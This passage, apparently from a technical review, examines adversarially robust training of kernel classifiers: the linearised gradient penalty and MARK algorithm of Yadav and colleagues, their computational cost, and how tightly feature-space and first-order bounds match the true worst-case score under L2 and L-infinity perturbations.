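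### Linearising the robust loss

Yadav and colleagues obtain a gradient penalty directly from the min-max problem. If both the loss and the score are linear near the training input, the attacker can add at most $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of the loss gradient. For two classes, the training problem becomes

$$\min_f\ \sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\ell_i(f(x_i))+\varepsilon\,\big|\ell_i'(f(x_i))\big|\,\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_q\Big)+\frac\lambda2\|f\|^2 ,$$

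with $\ell_i$ the loss for label $y_i$ and $q$ the dual exponent.

#### Derivatives in the solution

The objective depends on $f$ only through its values and its $d$ partial derivatives at the training inputs. For a twice differentiable kernel, a partial derivative is also a dot product, $\partial_j f(x_i)=\langle f,\partial_j k(\cdot,x_i)\rangle$, where the derivative acts on $x_i$. The proof of the representer theorem then works as before. Any part of $f$ orthogonal to the functions $k(\cdot,x_i)$ and their derivatives adds to the norm and changes nothing else, so the solution has the form

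$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\alpha_i\,k(x,x_i)+\beta_i^\top\nabla_{x_i}k(x,x_i)\Big).$$

When $\alpha_i$ is not zero, the bracket equals, to first order, $\alpha_i\,k(x,x_i+\beta_i/\alpha_i)$, which is a scaled kernel function with a shifted centre. The exact solution places its centres at the attacked inputs, and the new derivative terms let the approximate solution do nearly the same.

They also require more computation, because each training input now has $d+1$ coefficients instead of one, or 47 million in total for 60,000 images of 784 pixels. The need for derivatives rules out the Laplacian kernel, which often did better than the Gaussian under ordinary training.

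#### A convex version and its updates

The product of $|\ell_i'|$ and the gradient norm is not convex in $f$, so Yadav and colleagues replace $|\ell_i'|$ with its largest possible value, which is 1 for the logistic loss. Under an $L_\infty$ attack, the penalty at each point is then $\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_1$, however confidently the classifier gets that point right. At a score margin of 5, $|\ell_i'|$ is only 0.0067, so the convex penalty is about 150 times as large as the one in the linearised loss.

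An $L_1$ norm has a kink wherever an entry is zero, but it is also a maximum: $\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_1$ is the largest value of $\langle\nabla f(x_i),\delta_i\rangle$ over all $\delta_i$ with entries between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The algorithm keeps a stored $\delta_i$ for each training input and updates it together with the classifier. For each input in a random batch, it

- changes $\alpha_i$ by a gradient step on the ordinary loss,
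- subtracts a multiple of $\delta_i$ from $\beta_i$,
- adds a multiple of $\nabla f(x_i)$ to $\delta_i$ and clips the entries to $[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]$.

The last step resembles PGD, except that it always takes the gradient at the original input and never at the perturbed one. Convergence requires $\lambda>0$, yet the printed updates leave out the term that shrinks $f$ in proportion to $\lambda$. (With $\lambda=0$, Yadav and colleagues say, stopping early is an option that needs its own analysis.)

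#### Several classes

The multi-class algorithm is called MARK, for Multiclass Adversarially Robust Kernel machines. In general, the solution needs a separate vector $\beta_i$ for each training input and class, which comes to 471 million coefficients for the same 60,000 images and ten classes. Yadav and colleagues prove that the linearised problem has a solution in which the ten vectors for one training input are multiples of a single vector $\theta_i$. This makes sense because the attacker moves the input in one direction, and that move affects all ten scores. Using a shared $\theta_i$ reduces the number of coefficients to about 48 million.

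The restriction to multiples of one vector (a matrix of rank one) is not convex. MARK trains without it for one or two epochs (passes through the data), then approximately projects the result onto the set of functions that satisfy it, measuring distance in the RKHS norm.

For the cross-entropy loss, the penalty is $2\varepsilon$ times the largest $L_1$ norm among the ten class gradients. Unlike the Cross-Lipschitz penalty, it changes if we add the same function to every score, although this alters no decision. The gradient of the loss at a point is a weighted sum of the differences $\nabla f_j-\nabla f_y$, with weights that add up to less than 1, so $\varepsilon$ times the largest $L_1$ norm among these differences would also be a valid bound. This bound is never larger than the penalty.

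Yadav and colleagues trained Gaussian logistic regression this way on FashionMNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST, with $L_\infty$ budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 24/255. Robust accuracy was higher than with ordinary training, but accuracy on unperturbed inputs was lower. Training for ten epochs took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary logistic regression. A two-class model took 15 minutes instead of 5 seconds.

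All the gains are upper bounds from attacks that follow the gradients of the cross-entropy loss, and training penalised those same gradients. Yadav and colleagues also chose between two length scales for these models partly by accuracy under attack, which can favour a model on which the attack fails. This effect is probably small with only two candidates, but gains under an attack with another loss would be more convincing.

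### How loose is each replacement?

Yadav and colleagues make the fair objection that feature-space training in adv-SVM and in Wang's thesis is often too conservative. The penalty in their own method bounds the loss of a linearised score. The actual score can bend downwards between the training input and the edge of the perturbation budget, so the penalty is not quite the upper bound on the robust loss that they describe.

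The two-centre classifier shows both errors. From the training point $(-1,0)$, the lowest score that an $L_2$ attacker can reach, and the values that the two kinds of method use in its place, are:

| Lowest score within the budget | $\gamma=0.1$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ | $\gamma=0.1$, $\varepsilon=1.5$ | $\gamma=1$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ | $\gamma=1$, $\varepsilon=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-space bound | 0.149 | −0.186 | 0.050 | −0.893 |
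| True value | 0.177 | −0.177 | 0.673 | −0.673 |
| First-order estimate | 0.196 | −0.073 | 0.945 | 0.872 |

With the wide kernel, both replacements are close to the true worst case at the smaller budget. With the narrow kernel, the feature-space bound overstates the attacker's effect and the first-order estimate understates it. The bound is nearly zero at a budget of 0.5, although the attacker can lower the score by barely a third. The attacker can flip the decision at a budget of 1.5, where the first-order estimate is still 0.872. At that budget, the logistic loss plus the gradient penalty is 0.43, while the true worst loss is 1.09.

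The gradient is small at $(-1,0)$ because the input is the centre of its own kernel function, where the Gaussian is flat. The same is true of every training input of a narrow-kernel classifier. A gradient penalty is therefore small during training, however close the boundary is to the inputs.

A correction for the bending turns the first-order estimate into a genuine bound. For the Gaussian kernel, the second derivative of $f$ along any direction is at most $\sqrt3\,\|f\|/\sigma^2$ in size, by the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as before. So an $L_2$ attacker cannot lower the score by more than

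$$\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x)\|_2+\frac{\sqrt3\,\varepsilon^2}{2\sigma^2}\|f\| .$$

Both terms are convex in $f$, so training could use them instead of the gradient penalty alone. At a budget of 0.5, this bound gives lowest scores of 0.160 for the wide kernel and 0.338 for the narrow one, both closer to the true values than the feature-space bound gives. At a budget of 1.5, it is much worse because the correction grows with the square of the budget.

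On images, the length scale determines whether any norm-based bound is usable. For FashionMNIST, Yadav and colleagues trained with a length scale of 2 and an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, which allows an $L_2$ change of 0.88 and gives a feature-space budget $\rho$ of 0.43. For two classes of equal size, training then returns the zero function unless the average similarity between images of the same class is at least 0.37, which corresponds to a distance of 2.8. The median distance between MNIST digits is about 10, so adv-SVM with these settings would almost certainly return the zero function on them. The corrected first-order bound would be little more useful, since its second term alone is $0.17\|f\|$.

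With a length scale of 10, $\rho$ falls to 0.09, and feature-space training becomes feasible. Experiments would need to show whether a kernel that wide also gives useful accuracy. Yadav and colleagues did not include adv-SVM, so there is no comparison of the two approaches on the same data. A fair comparison would tune the length scale separately for each method and report certified radii as well as attack distances, because a gradient penalty can increase the attack distances without moving the boundary.
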